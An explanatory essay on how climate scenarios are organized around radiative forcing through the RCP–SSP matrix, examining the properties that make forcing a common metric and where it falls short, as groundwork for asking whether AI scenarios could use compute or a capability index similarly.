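# Whether AI scenarios can share a common metric, as climate scenarios share radiative forcing

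## How climate scenarios are organized around radiative forcing

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop and how it might affect economies, governments and the public. Different scenarios describe the technology in different terms, so a reader comparing two of them may not be able to tell whether they differ about the technology or about society's response to it. Climate researchers faced a similar difficulty and settled on one physical quantity, radiative forcing, for comparing scenarios. Whether some quantity could do the same for AI is an open question. The candidates are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and a capability index (one score per model, estimated from its results on many tests). Judging them requires knowing how the climate framework works.

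### Radiative forcing and the three research communities

The Earth absorbs energy from the Sun and sends energy back to space as heat. When greenhouse gases accumulate in the air, less heat escapes, and the planet warms until the outgoing flow matches the incoming flow again. Radiative forcing is the initial change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other agents, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Other agents include aerosols, which are fine particles that on the whole cool the planet, and changes in land use such as clearing forest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, explains in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* that emissions and land use affect the climate by disturbing the energy budget at the top of the atmosphere. Since every agent's contribution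 has the same unit, researchers can add them up and describe a mixture of gases and particles with a single number.

van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, name three research communities that needed scenarios in common. Integrated assessment modellers simulate the economy, the energy system and the use of land. They calculate the emissions that follow and estimate what it would cost to reduce them. Climate modellers take emissions, concentrations and land use as inputs and calculate temperature, rainfall and extreme weather. Researchers on impacts, adaptation and vulnerability then study the risks that a changed climate brings for people and ecosystems, and how societies might prepare.

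These communities depend on one another's results. A study of future flooding, for example, needs rainfall from a climate model and a projection of how many people will live on the flood plain. If the two inputs assume incompatible futures, the result is hard to interpret. Likewise, an estimate of what it costs to cut emissions under one scenario is not directly comparable with an estimate of climate damage under another. Shared scenarios reduce this problem, and they also spare a specialist in crop disease from having to forecast world population. Forcing was a natural choice for organizing the scenarios because it is the point at which integrated assessment modellers hand their results to climate modellers.

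### From emissions storylines to a matrix

The previous generation of scenarios came from the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, published in 2000, which contained four main storylines. *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, a review of health research, summarizes several of them: A1 had rapid economic growth and a population that peaks in mid-century and then declines, A2 had a regionalized world with high population growth, and B1 had a global focus on sustainability. Modellers estimated the emissions from these storylines, and climate modellers used those emissions as inputs.

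The work therefore ran in sequence, with climate modellers waiting for emissions scenarios and impact researchers waiting for climate projections. Skeptical Science's *Climate Science Glossary* quotes the IPCC as saying that scenarios often took many years to be ready for impact studies. A change early in the sequence also meant rerunning the later simulations. The storylines of 2000 left out climate policy, and Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, judged that existing scenarios had not adequately examined mitigation (cutting emissions) or adaptation (adjusting to a changed climate).

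In April 2006 the IPCC decided to stop coordinating scenarios itself and leave the task to researchers. In September 2007 it convened more than 130 people at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to discuss how to do it. Its report on the meeting, *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions*, describes a parallel process. Researchers would first pick a few pathways of radiative forcing from the published literature. Climate modellers could start their simulations from these at once, while integrated assessment modellers worked on new socioeconomic and emissions scenarios. The integrated assessment teams did not have to follow the chosen pathways and could develop quite different societies.

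Representatives of the policy community wanted the selection to include a very low pathway, in which forcing peaks at about 3 W/m² before 2100 and then declines. The lowest one in the literature came from the IMAGE model, and no other model of its class had reproduced it. The meeting recommended it, provided an evaluation panel first found it scientifically sound.

Moss and colleagues set out the parallel process in *Nature* in February 2010, and the modelling teams published the finished forcing pathways in 2011. The accounts of society came next, along with the grid that combines them with the pathways. Van Vuuren and colleagues described the grid in a special issue of *Climatic Change*, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014.

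### The rows: four levels of forcing

The grid, called the scenario matrix, has levels of forcing as its rows and societies as its columns. The original rows come from four representative concentration pathways (RCPs). Each RCP, or forcing pathway, is a course of emissions and concentrations named for the forcing it reaches in 2100. The table gives the values that van Vuuren and colleagues list. The CO₂-equivalent concentration is the amount of carbon dioxide, in parts per million (ppm), that would produce the same forcing on its own.

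| Forcing pathway | Forcing in 2100 | CO₂-equivalent concentration | Direction of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 8.5 W/m² | 1,350 ppm | Rising |
| RCP6.0 | 6.0 W/m² | 850 ppm | Stabilizing |
| RCP4.5 | 4.5 W/m² | 650 ppm | Stabilizing |
| RCP2.6 | 2.6 W/m² | 450 ppm | Declining |

Besides a forcing level, each RCP includes maps of emissions on a grid of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, because climate models need the location of emissions as an input. It also includes land use and land cover. The forcing levels are a convention, and researchers can add others where policy discussions call for them. Van Vuuren and colleagues show this by including an extra row at 3.7 W/m² in their illustrations.

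### The columns: five societies

The columns are the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how society might develop over the century. Each SSP combines a narrative with figures for variables such as population and economic growth. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) defines them as reference pathways, which assume no climate change, no climate impacts and no new climate policy.

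This makes every SSP somewhat unrealistic, since no society will get through the century without climate change. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the pathways may not be plausible as forecasts and say this is by design. In their biodiversity example, an SSP describes the state of species and ecosystems if the climate changed no further, and a researcher can then add climate change and measure the difference. If the storyline already included damage from climate change, the researcher would count it twice. For a similar reason, the SSPs include causes of emissions, such as population growth, but not the emissions, which modellers calculate.

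O'Neill and colleagues chose the five societies by working backwards from what climate research needed to know. They asked what would make it hard for a society to cut its emissions and what would make it hard to adapt to climate change, and used those two difficulties as the axes of a space. This method was unusual. Scenario writers often start with two uncertain driving forces, combine them, and describe the worlds that result.

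Challenges to mitigation come partly from emissions that would be high without climate policy, for instance because the population is growing fast or the energy supply relies on coal and oil. They also come from a lack of the technology, money, institutions or political will to cut emissions. Challenges to adaptation depend on who is exposed to a hazard, how badly it affects them and how well they can respond. A population concentrated on a coast is exposed to rising seas, and a storm surge does more damage where houses are poorly built. A heat wave is more dangerous in a city with many elderly residents, though a good public health system reduces the harm.

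Four SSPs are at the corners of this space and one is in the middle. The names and population figures below come from *Depopulation and aging*, a study of climate resilience in Croatia.

| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | Low | About 7 billion |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | About 9 billion |
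| SSP3, regional rivalry | High | High | About 13 billion |
| SSP4, inequality | Low | High | About 9 billion |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | About 7 billion |

SSP5 shows why the framework needs two axes for society, because it has no obvious place on a single scale from good to bad futures. Its people are rich enough to protect themselves, but their wealth depends on fossil fuels, and much of their energy infrastructure has to change before emissions fall.

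Researchers in this field call a row or a column a "pathway" and use "scenario" for the combination of a forcing level and a society in one cell. RCP4.5 alone does not commit its users to any account of society, and SSP3 alone includes no climate change. One cell can hold many scenarios from different teams.

### Shared policy assumptions

To put a society in a low-forcing row, a modeller has to explain how it got there. Without climate policy, SSP3 leads to forcing above 2.6 W/m², so the modeller has to specify which countries act, when they start and how. Shared policy assumptions, the third element of the framework, are a common set of answers to these questions. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, call them the "glue" between the societies and the climate simulations.

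A set of policy assumptions covers goals, instruments and obstacles. The goal might be a limit on forcing, and the instruments include carbon taxes, emissions trading, subsidies for low-carbon technology and, for adaptation, an international fund for poor countries. An obstacle might be a group of countries that stays outside any climate agreement until 2050, or land where no government can collect a carbon price. Since the row of the matrix already fixes the long-term forcing goal, Kriegler and colleagues also define a reduced version that omits it. A modeller can then hold the society and the forcing level constant and vary only how that level is reached.

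The illustrative sets of policy assumptions vary widely. In one, global cooperation on mitigation starts early and covers all energy supply and use, and carbon pricing also applies to land. In another, cooperation starts late and remains weak, and policy covers only electricity and industry. These differences have a large effect on cost. If one team assumes a single world carbon market and another assumes different regional rules, their estimates of the cost of reaching 4.5 W/m² are not comparable, even when both use the same SSP.

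Kriegler and colleagues expect some societies to reach a forcing of 6.0 or 8.5 W/m² with no climate policy, while limiting it to 4.5 W/m² requires some policy and limiting it to 2.6 W/m² requires more.

The line between policy assumptions and the storyline can be hard to draw. A government may require utilities to buy renewable power to reduce fuel imports, to protect the climate, or both. Kriegler and colleagues propose asking whether the government would adopt the policy, at the same strength, in a world without climate policy. If so, the policy belongs to the SSP. If the government adopts or tightens it only for the sake of the climate, the policy or the extra strictness belongs to the policy assumptions. They concede that some cases will still require judgment. Policies already in force, such as the European Union's emissions trading system, are also difficult, because a reference case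 without them already differs from reality. For these, Kriegler and colleagues propose a minimal set of "existing policy" assumptions that a modeller can add to any SSP.

### Reading down a column and along a row

A researcher reading down a column holds the society fixed and varies the forcing level. For SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway, a modelling team first runs its model without climate policy and records the forcing in 2100. The team then adds policy, such as a rising carbon price, until forcing in 2100 falls to 4.5 W/m², and tightens the policy further to reach 2.6 W/m². Every run starts from the same assumptions about population growth, education and institutions, so the difference in cost between runs reflects the stricter target. A target takes more effort the further it lies below the forcing that the society would reach without policy. SSP5 has high challenges to mitigation,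 so the same reduction should cost more there than in SSP1.

Impact researchers can use the same column. They compare climate damage under SSP2 at each level of forcing and weigh the avoided damage against the cost of mitigation. A strict climate policy changes the energy system and perhaps economic growth, so the society is not exactly the same at every level. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect that such changes would often be too small to turn one SSP into another.

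Scenarios in the same row share a forcing level but differ in society, so comparing them shows differences in vulnerability. At a given forcing level, SSP1 and SSP3 face a broadly similar range of global climates, but SSP3 has almost twice as many people in 2100, lower incomes and less ability to adapt. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes a large comparison of this kind that used degrees of warming instead of forcing levels. Exposure to risks in water, energy and land roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times greater under SSP3 than under SSP1, a larger difference than warming from 1.5°C to 3°C made globally.

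A study can make both comparisons with only three scenarios. *Water quality management could halve future water scarcity cost-effectively* does so for the Pearl River basin in China in 2050, using SSP2 at 2.6 W/m², SSP2 at 8.5 W/m² and SSP5 at 8.5 W/m². Comparing the two SSP2 scenarios isolates the effect of the climate, and comparing the two 8.5 W/m² scenarios isolates the effect of economic development.

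Reviewers can also use the matrix to sort existing studies. Suppose a dozen teams have published estimates of the cost of climate policy, some assuming fast technological progress and close cooperation, others assuming little of either. By assigning each study to a cell, a reviewer can compare studies with similar assumptions. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that this requires agreed criteria for deciding when a scenario matches a given SSP or forcing level. Researchers have used the framework widely. The 2020 review counts more than 1,380 analyses that use the SSPs, more than 700 of which combine them with forcing pathways.

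### Cells that stay empty

Some combinations of society and forcing level do not make sense, although the framework relies on researchers being able to combine the two. Van Vuuren and colleagues give the example of a society that uses energy efficiently and adopts low-carbon sources for reasons such as a broader wish for sustainable development. Even without climate policy, such a society may emit too little to reach 8.5 W/m² by 2100. To model that combination, a researcher would have to make the society burn fuels that it gives up in its own storyline.

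Cells at the bottom of the matrix can also be empty, because a storyline limits which policies can be assumed and therefore how low forcing can go. A world of hostile regional blocs, for example, is unlikely to agree on a global carbon market, and some low targets are out of reach without broad participation.

When modelling teams tried to fill the matrix, they could not produce scenarios for some cells at the highest and lowest forcing levels. O'Neill and colleagues reported in their 2020 review that a number of models could reach 8.5 W/m² only under SSP5. Under SSP3, they could reach neither 2.6 W/m² nor 1.9 W/m², a level that researchers added later to represent the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. The most extreme forcing levels are therefore available to only some of the societies, so the two axes are not fully independent.

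Many published studies use these doubtful combinations anyway, sometimes with good reason. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of nutrients flowing into the Baltic Sea, combines RCP8.5 with SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5. It justifies the SSP1 pairing by arguing that its projections extend only to the 2050s, when RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 have diverged less than they do by 2100, and that melting Arctic peatland could add emissions beyond those society produces directly. Other studies use only the population figures from an SSP, or use an unlikely pairing to test how sensitive a result is. O'Neill and colleagues are less concerned about these limited uses, but they ask for greater care in other cases and suggest that researchers develop indicators of whether a study's combination is consistent with the framework.

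## What makes radiative forcing work as a common metric

The matrix works only if one number can represent a whole course of emissions. Climate researchers labelled its rows with radiative forcing, though they could have used total emissions, the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) or the temperature in 2100. Forcing suits the purpose because it meets six conditions, which an AI metric would also need to meet, at least roughly.

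1. Additivity: different causes convert to one unit, and their contributions add up.
2. Sufficiency: once researchers know the metric's value, how society reached it adds little about the next stage of the causal chain.
3. Many routes: quite different societies can reach the same value.
4. Separability: researchers can state the society and the value independently and then combine them.
5. Known response: researchers have an estimate, with a range, of the effect of a given value on the next stage.
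6. Stable definition: the metric keeps its meaning for decades, so that old and new scenarios remain comparable.

Van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly state separability and many routes as the two key assumptions of their framework. The other four are inferences from the physics and from how climate researchers use forcing, so the list as a whole does not come from the climate literature.

### Adding up unlike causes

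The causes of climate change differ widely in how they act and how long they last. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space, and part of each year's emissions stays in the air for centuries. Methane also absorbs heat, but chemical reactions remove most of it within a couple of decades. Aerosols reflect sunlight and alter clouds, and rain washes most of them out within weeks. Physicists can calculate how much each one adds to or subtracts from the Earth's energy balance in the same unit, watts per square metre. By the IPCC's convention, warming influences are positive and cooling influences are negative.

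*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the forcing that human activity had caused by 2025, relative to 1750.

| Cause | Forcing in 2025 (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +2.37 |
| Methane | +0.57 |
| Ozone | +0.48 |
| Halogenated gases, such as refrigerants | +0.41 |
| Nitrous oxide | +0.23 |
| Aerosols | −0.96 |
| Total, including smaller causes | +3.10 |

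The six causes listed already sum to 3.10 W/m² because the smaller causes not listed, such as soot on snow, aircraft condensation trails and changes in land use, nearly cancel. The total rose by 0.13 W/m² between 2024 and 2025, and Forster and colleagues attribute 0.11 of that to a large fall in smoke from burning vegetation. The same sum includes the effects of less smoke and more greenhouse gas, although the two changes are unrelated.

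Forcings add up only approximately, because some gases absorb heat at the same wavelengths, so the presence of one reduces the effect of another. *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, methane, and nitrous oxide* (Etminan, 2016) gives formulas that include the overlap between carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, which the IPCC's earlier formulas left out. The total is also uncertain. Forster and colleagues give a range of 0.40 to 1.58 W/m² for the cooling by aerosols, which is the main reason the total could be anywhere from 2.35 to 3.83 W/m².

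### CO₂-equivalence and the weight of methane

For carbon dioxide alone, a short formula gives the forcing to a good approximation:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

The forcing from CO₂ is approximately F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀), where F is in W/m², C is the concentration of CO₂, C₀ is the concentration before industrialization (here 278 ppm) and ln is the natural logarithm. *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases* (Myhre, Highwood and colleagues, 1998) gave the constant 5.35, and the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 adopted it. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the concentration adds the same forcing, about 3.7 W/m². CO₂ already absorbs most of the heat at the wavelengths where it absorbs best, so each further tonne has less effect than the one before.

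A reader can use this formula to check the labels of the four forcing pathways against their CO₂-equivalent concentrations. For the lowest pathway, at 450 ppm, 450 divided by 278 is 1.619, the natural logarithm of 1.619 is 0.482, and 5.35 times 0.482 is 2.58 W/m². The same steps give 4.54 W/m² for 650 ppm, 5.98 for 850 ppm and 8.45 for 1,350 ppm. Rounded to one decimal place, these results match the labels 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5.

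A total forcing can also be converted back into an equivalent concentration of CO₂. The total in 2025 was 3.10 W/m², which corresponds to about 496 ppm of CO₂-equivalent, although the air contained only 425.6 ppm of CO₂. The difference is the net effect of everything else in the table.

A CO₂-equivalent concentration compares gases by their forcing at one moment. Governments and companies more often use CO₂-equivalent emissions, which compare tonnes released. Since methane disappears much faster than CO₂, its weight in this comparison depends on how many years one counts. The usual method divides the total forcing that a tonne of methane causes over a fixed period by the total from a tonne of CO₂ over the same period. Over 20 years a tonne of methane counts as roughly 80 tonnes of CO₂, and over 100 years as a little under 30. The physics of methane is the same in both cases, so the figures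 differ only because of the period chosen, and that choice can reasonably depend on whether one is more worried about the next few decades or the next century.

The choice of time horizon has a large effect on emissions totals. Using 100-year weights, Forster and colleagues estimate that global greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were 56.8 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, including 9.3 billion (16%) from methane. If methane were given its 20-year weight and the other gases' weights stayed the same, it would contribute about 26 billion tonnes, or roughly 35% of a larger total.

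Total emissions in CO₂-equivalent would therefore make a poor label for the rows. The IPCC finds that pathways with the same total, calculated with 100-year weights, rarely lead to the same estimated temperature. The temperature outcome of "net zero" greenhouse gas emissions also depends on the weighting. Temperature typically peaks and then declines after the world reaches net zero as calculated with 100-year weights. It roughly levels off if net zero is calculated with newer methods, which relate the rate of methane emissions to the accumulated total of CO₂.

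Radiative forcing avoids the need to weight gases against each other because modellers calculate the concentration of each gas year by year, including the decay of methane, before converting to a common unit. Other tasks still require weights, such as deciding how much CO₂ a company may emit in exchange for cutting methane.

### Why the source of the forcing matters little

The IPCC uses a simple equation for the response of the global climate:

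ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

ΔF is the forcing, and ΔT is the change it causes in global average surface temperature. The feedback parameter, α, is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. ΔN is the remaining imbalance, the rate at which the planet is still gaining energy. Warming continues until αΔT cancels ΔF and ΔN is zero.

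The equation has no term for the source of ΔF, so one watt per square metre from burning coal causes the same warming as one from cattle, provided α is the same for both.

In practice α is only nearly the same for different causes, and the IPCC has refined its definition of forcing to bring the values closer together. The older definition measured forcing after the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, had adjusted to a new gas. The current one, called effective radiative forcing, also includes changes in clouds, water vapour and the lower atmosphere that a gas or particle causes directly, rather than by warming or cooling the surface. Under this definition, one watt per square metre produces more similar warming whatever the cause. Some differences remain, mainly for causes concentrated in particular regions.

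All of this concerns the global climate. Forcing alone does not determine human harm, which comes later in the causal chain and also depends on the socioeconomic storyline. The matrix therefore needs columns for storylines as well as rows for forcing levels.

The mix of gases can also affect how much harm occurs. O'Neill and colleagues mention that higher CO₂ concentrations could benefit some crops. Methane has no such direct effect, so two pathways with equal forcing could affect a farmer differently if one had more CO₂ and the other more methane.

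### One level, many societies

Emissions from energy use depend on the number of people, their incomes, the energy needed to produce those incomes and the carbon content of that energy. A high value for one can offset a low value for another. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two standard scenarios that both reach about 8.5 W/m² in 2100. RCP8.5, the older one, assumes high population growth, low income growth and only modest improvements in energy efficiency. SSP5-8.5 assumes low population growth and high income growth. Both lead to high energy demand and emissions.

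Different kinds of society can also lead to the same level of forcing in rows below the highest. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the IPCC's scenarios of 2000 already included several societies for each forcing level. They also cite very little correlation, among published scenarios with climate policy, between forcing and individual assumptions about population or the economy. If each forcing level went with only one kind of society, a scenario's row would determine its column, and a list could replace the matrix.

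Researchers must also be able to describe a society separately from its emissions. This may not be possible even if several societies could reach 4.5 W/m². The SSPs allow it by leaving out both emissions and new climate policy, so a modeller can take one SSP and ask what that society would need to reach a given forcing level.

Climate modelling is easy to separate from assumptions about society, because a climate model needs the amounts of gases and particles in the air and the state of the land surface, but not information about elections, incomes or trade. Describing societies separately from the climate is more artificial, since climate change and climate policy do alter societies, and the empty cells of the matrix show the limits of this approach.

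### How much warming a given forcing causes

A common metric is more useful if researchers can estimate what a given value would lead to. For forcing, the main estimate is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that results if the CO₂ concentration doubles and stays there until the energy balance is restored. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. It considers 2.5 to 4°C the likely range (at least 66% probable) and 2 to 5°C the very likely range (at least 90%).

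These figures rest on several kinds of evidence, including the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence counts against a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but the IPCC cannot rule out one above 5°C. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty among the feedbacks.

The IPCC puts the effective forcing from a doubling of CO₂ at 3.93 W/m². Dividing 3°C by 3.93 gives about 0.76°C of eventual warming for each watt per square metre. The table applies this ratio to the four forcing levels. Its other columns use the ends of the sensitivity ranges in place of 3°C. The table leaves out the smaller uncertainty in the 3.93.

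| Forcing | Best estimate of equilibrium warming | Likely range | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 W/m² | 2.0°C | 1.7–2.6°C | 1.3–3.3°C |
| 4.5 W/m² | 3.4°C | 2.9–4.6°C | 2.3–5.7°C |
| 6.0 W/m² | 4.6°C | 3.8–6.1°C | 3.1–7.6°C |
| 8.5 W/m² | 6.5°C | 5.4–8.7°C | 4.3–10.8°C |

The ranges overlap so much that 4.5 W/m² with a high sensitivity produces more warming than 8.5 W/m² with a low one. However, sensitivity is a property of the Earth and is broadly the same in every row. Whatever the true sensitivity is, 8.5 W/m² causes nearly twice as much warming as 4.5 W/m². Researchers can therefore rank and compare the rows with much more confidence than they can predict the warming in any one of them.

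The table assumes that forcing stays constant for centuries, so it does not predict temperatures in 2100. At the end of the century, forcing is still rising in RCP8.5 and falling in RCP2.6. The equation is also a linear approximation, but the IPCC expects extra heat loss to counteract warming less strongly as the planet warms, so the figures for the highest levels are probably too low.

Warming takes a long time to catch up with forcing because the oceans absorb so much heat. Forster and colleagues estimate human-induced warming in 2025 at 1.37°C, but 3.10 W/m² would eventually cause about 2.4°C. With a sensitivity of 3°C, α is about −1.3 W/m² per °C, so the warming so far offsets about 1.8 of the 3.1 W/m². The remaining 1.3 W/m² is still heating the planet, mostly the oceans.

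Projections also show a gap between warming by a given date and warming at equilibrium. Sarofim and colleagues combined a large set of possible future emissions, based on expert judgment, with a simple climate model. Their median forcing in 2100 is 5.1 W/m², which would cause about 3.9°C of warming at equilibrium, but their median temperature rise by then is 2.8°C.

To estimate warming within a human lifetime, researchers often use the transient climate response, which is the warming when CO₂ has doubled after rising 1% a year for 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (IntelliNews) reports a newer estimate of 2.25°C, based on satellite measurements of the energy balance, which the researchers say needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, the expected warming in every row will rise, but no scenario will change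 rows.

### Revisions to the definition

Scientists have revised how they calculate forcing several times since the IPCC used simplified formulas for it in 1990. Myhre and colleagues recalculated the forcing from carbon dioxide with three models of how radiation passes through the air and found it 15% lower than the IPCC had estimated. In its 2001 report, the IPCC kept the form of its 1990 formula but changed the constant, which lowered the estimated forcing from a doubling of CO₂ from roughly 4.4 to 3.7 W/m². The estimate rose to 3.93 W/m² when the IPCC adopted effective forcing and newer calculations.

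Estimates of methane's forcing have changed more than those of carbon dioxide's. Etminan included methane's absorption of sunlight as well as heat, which raised its forcing between 1750 and 2011 by about 25%, from 0.48 to 0.61 W/m². For carbon dioxide, the new calculation was within 1% of the IPCC's value over the same period, but about 10% higher at a concentration of 2,000 ppm. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021) includes a later set of simplified formulas.

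The unit, the starting year of 1750 and the practice of adding up causes have stayed fixed, although the definition, strictly speaking, has not. In 2001 the IPCC put the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases at 2.43 W/m² in 1998, and Forster and colleagues give 3.58 W/m² for 2025. Most of that increase reflects higher concentrations. For CO₂ in 2025, the formula with its 1998 constant gives 2.28 W/m², about 4% below the current estimate of 2.37. Researchers can also recalculate an old pathway with a new formula, because its concentrations are on record.

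### Forcing as the hand-over point between models

The number in a pathway's label is only approximately its forcing in 2100. In the scenario database of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, RCP8.5 reaches 8.4 W/m² in 2100 and SSP5-8.5 reaches 8.7. Climate models calculate forcing in slightly different ways, so they also get different values from the same concentrations. In the estimates collected by Sarofim and colleagues, most models reach 8.9 W/m² under SSP5-8.5. One model, EC-Earth3-Veg, reaches 9.2 under SSP5-8.5 but only 7.8 under RCP8.5.

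A forcing level such as 8.5 serves as a label that lets people find and compare pathways. Climate models run on the concentrations, emissions maps and land-use data behind that label, and sharing these data allows different models to simulate the same pathway. A team that published only a forcing level for 2100 would have given climate modellers nothing to run.

The remaining reason for choosing forcing is its place between integrated assessment models and climate models, where one community's results become the other's input.

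Labeling scenarios by another point in the chain would have divided the work less conveniently. If the rows had been temperatures, an integrated assessment team would have had to assume a climate sensitivity before labeling its own scenario, and each new estimate of sensitivity could have moved scenarios to a different row. Researchers who study floods or harvests might still have preferred temperature, which Sarofim and colleagues consider more relevant to effects on society.

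Emissions leave out an uncertain step, because oceans, forests and soils absorb part of the CO₂ and may absorb less of it as the planet warms. In projections by Sarofim and colleagues, the probability that annual CO₂ emissions in 2100 exceed those of SSP5-8.5 is 0.03%, but the probability that forcing exceeds 8.5 W/m² is about 0.5%. For SSP3-7.0, a scenario that reaches 7 W/m², the corresponding figures are about 1% and 7%. The uncertain response of the carbon cycle and of methane accounts for much of the difference. A climate modeller who starts from a forcing pathway can leave that uncertainty to others and study how the climate responds to the forcing. Most climate models in the international comparisons already took concentrations as their input, so neither climate modellers nor scenario developers had to change what they produced.

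## Where forcing falls short as a label for scenarios

Climate researchers no longer name their main scenarios by forcing level. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling groups around the world run a common set of scenarios through their climate models every six to seven years. Scenario names in the fifth and sixth rounds included forcing levels, as in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. For the seventh round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios named for the course of their emissions.

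### The seven CMIP7 scenarios

The table combines the scenarios' design with figures from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Negative emissions mean that people remove more CO₂ from the air than they add. The warming figures are relative to 1850–1900 and come from FaIR, a simple climate model, so the full climate models may give somewhat different values.

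| Scenario | Course of emissions | Underlying SSP | Net CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | SSP3 | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 continue unchanged | SSP2 | 34 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-low | High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall | SSP5 | −1 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | SSP2 | −9 | 2.3°C |
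| Low | Cuts that keep warming likely below 2°C | SSP2 | −9 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then very large removals | SSP2 | −25 | 1.7°C |
| Very low | The fastest plausible cuts | SSP1 | −6 | 1.6°C |

The set has no baseline without climate policy. Even the high scenario starts from today's policies and assumes that governments abandon them. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) had argued for including a pathway well above current policies, to show what the world had avoided and so help researchers calculate the benefits of climate action. Van Vuuren and colleagues included only futures they considered plausible, and assigned no probabilities to the seven scenarios. They suggested that others produce the counterfactual ones.

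The SSPs still supply the assumptions about society, with population and income projections updated in 2024. But different societies can produce fairly similar emissions, as modelling teams found when they tried both SSP3 and SSP5 for the high scenario. They chose SSP3 because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful for studying damage. For the high-to-low scenario they chose SSP5, because its wealth, technology and strong international institutions make a late, rapid cut in emissions easier to explain.

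Van Vuuren and colleagues call these storylines illustrative and expect researchers to combine the climate results with other assumptions about society. This assumes that a climate simulation made for one scenario can also be used for another with similar global forcing over time. So although the scenario names no longer include forcing, it still determines which scenarios can share a simulation. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, impact researchers commonly take the simulated climate of SSP2-4.5 and vary the population or income, because no full climate model ran SSP1-4.5 or SSP3-4.5 in the last round.

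### Local effects of aerosols and land use

Aerosols are hard to fit to that premise. Greenhouse gases such as CO₂ mix throughout the atmosphere, so it hardly matters where they are emitted. Aerosols stay closer to their source, where they can alter clouds and rainfall as well as temperature. A global average combines their cooling with the warming from greenhouse gases and doesn't show where each occurs.

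Scenarios can reach similar total forcing with different mixes of emissions. *SSP3*, a paper on one modelling team's version of that pathway, reports that without climate policy SSP3 reaches about the same forcing in 2100 as SSP2, although it emits more CO₂. This is mainly because of SSP3's high aerosol emissions, which come from heavy coal use and weak air-quality laws.

In *Recognizing distinctiveness of SSP3-7.0 for use in impact assessments*, Shiogama, Fujimori and colleagues (2024) find that the same aerosols significantly suppress the increase in precipitation under SSP3-7.0. Aerosol emissions fall in the other main scenarios of that round, but in SSP3-7.0 they rise or change little. Its designers wanted climate modellers to be able to study extreme aerosol emissions. Impact researchers later adopted it as a high-end scenario, perhaps without knowing its original purpose. A flood study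 that used it could underestimate rainfall in an equally warm world with cleaner air.

Land use can matter even when two scenarios have the same forcing from greenhouse gases and aerosols. *Greenhouse Gas Policy Influences Climate via Direct Effects of Land-Use Change* (Jones, Collins et al., 2013) compares two scenarios that both limit this forcing to 4.5 W/m² in 2100. In the standard version, a carbon tax covers all emissions, including those from clearing forests, and forests expand. In the alternative, the tax covers only fossil fuels and industry. Power producers switch to burning crops and storing the CO₂ underground, and farmers clear forest to grow the crops. The clearing releases more CO₂, so meeting the target requires still more crops. By 2100 the alternative has 52% less forest than the standard version.

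Jones and colleagues then ran both scenarios through a climate model with identical concentrations of gases and aerosols, changing only the land. The world warmed by 1.2°C over the century in the standard version and by 0.7°C in the alternative, mainly because cleared land reflects more sunlight than forest. The effect varied by region, and some ended up cooler than in 2005.

Part of this difference is an accounting problem. *Full effects of land use change in the representative concentration pathways* (Davies-Barnard, Valdes and colleagues, 2014) also points out that the forcing targets counted the greenhouse gases from land-use change but omitted its physical effects, such as a brighter surface. With those effects included, forcing in the alternative scenario was about 1 W/m² lower, so the scenario belonged in a different row of the matrix. Better accounting would correct the global figure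 but not the uneven regional effects. The experiment also used only one climate model and an extreme case, which Jones and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the expansion of farming.

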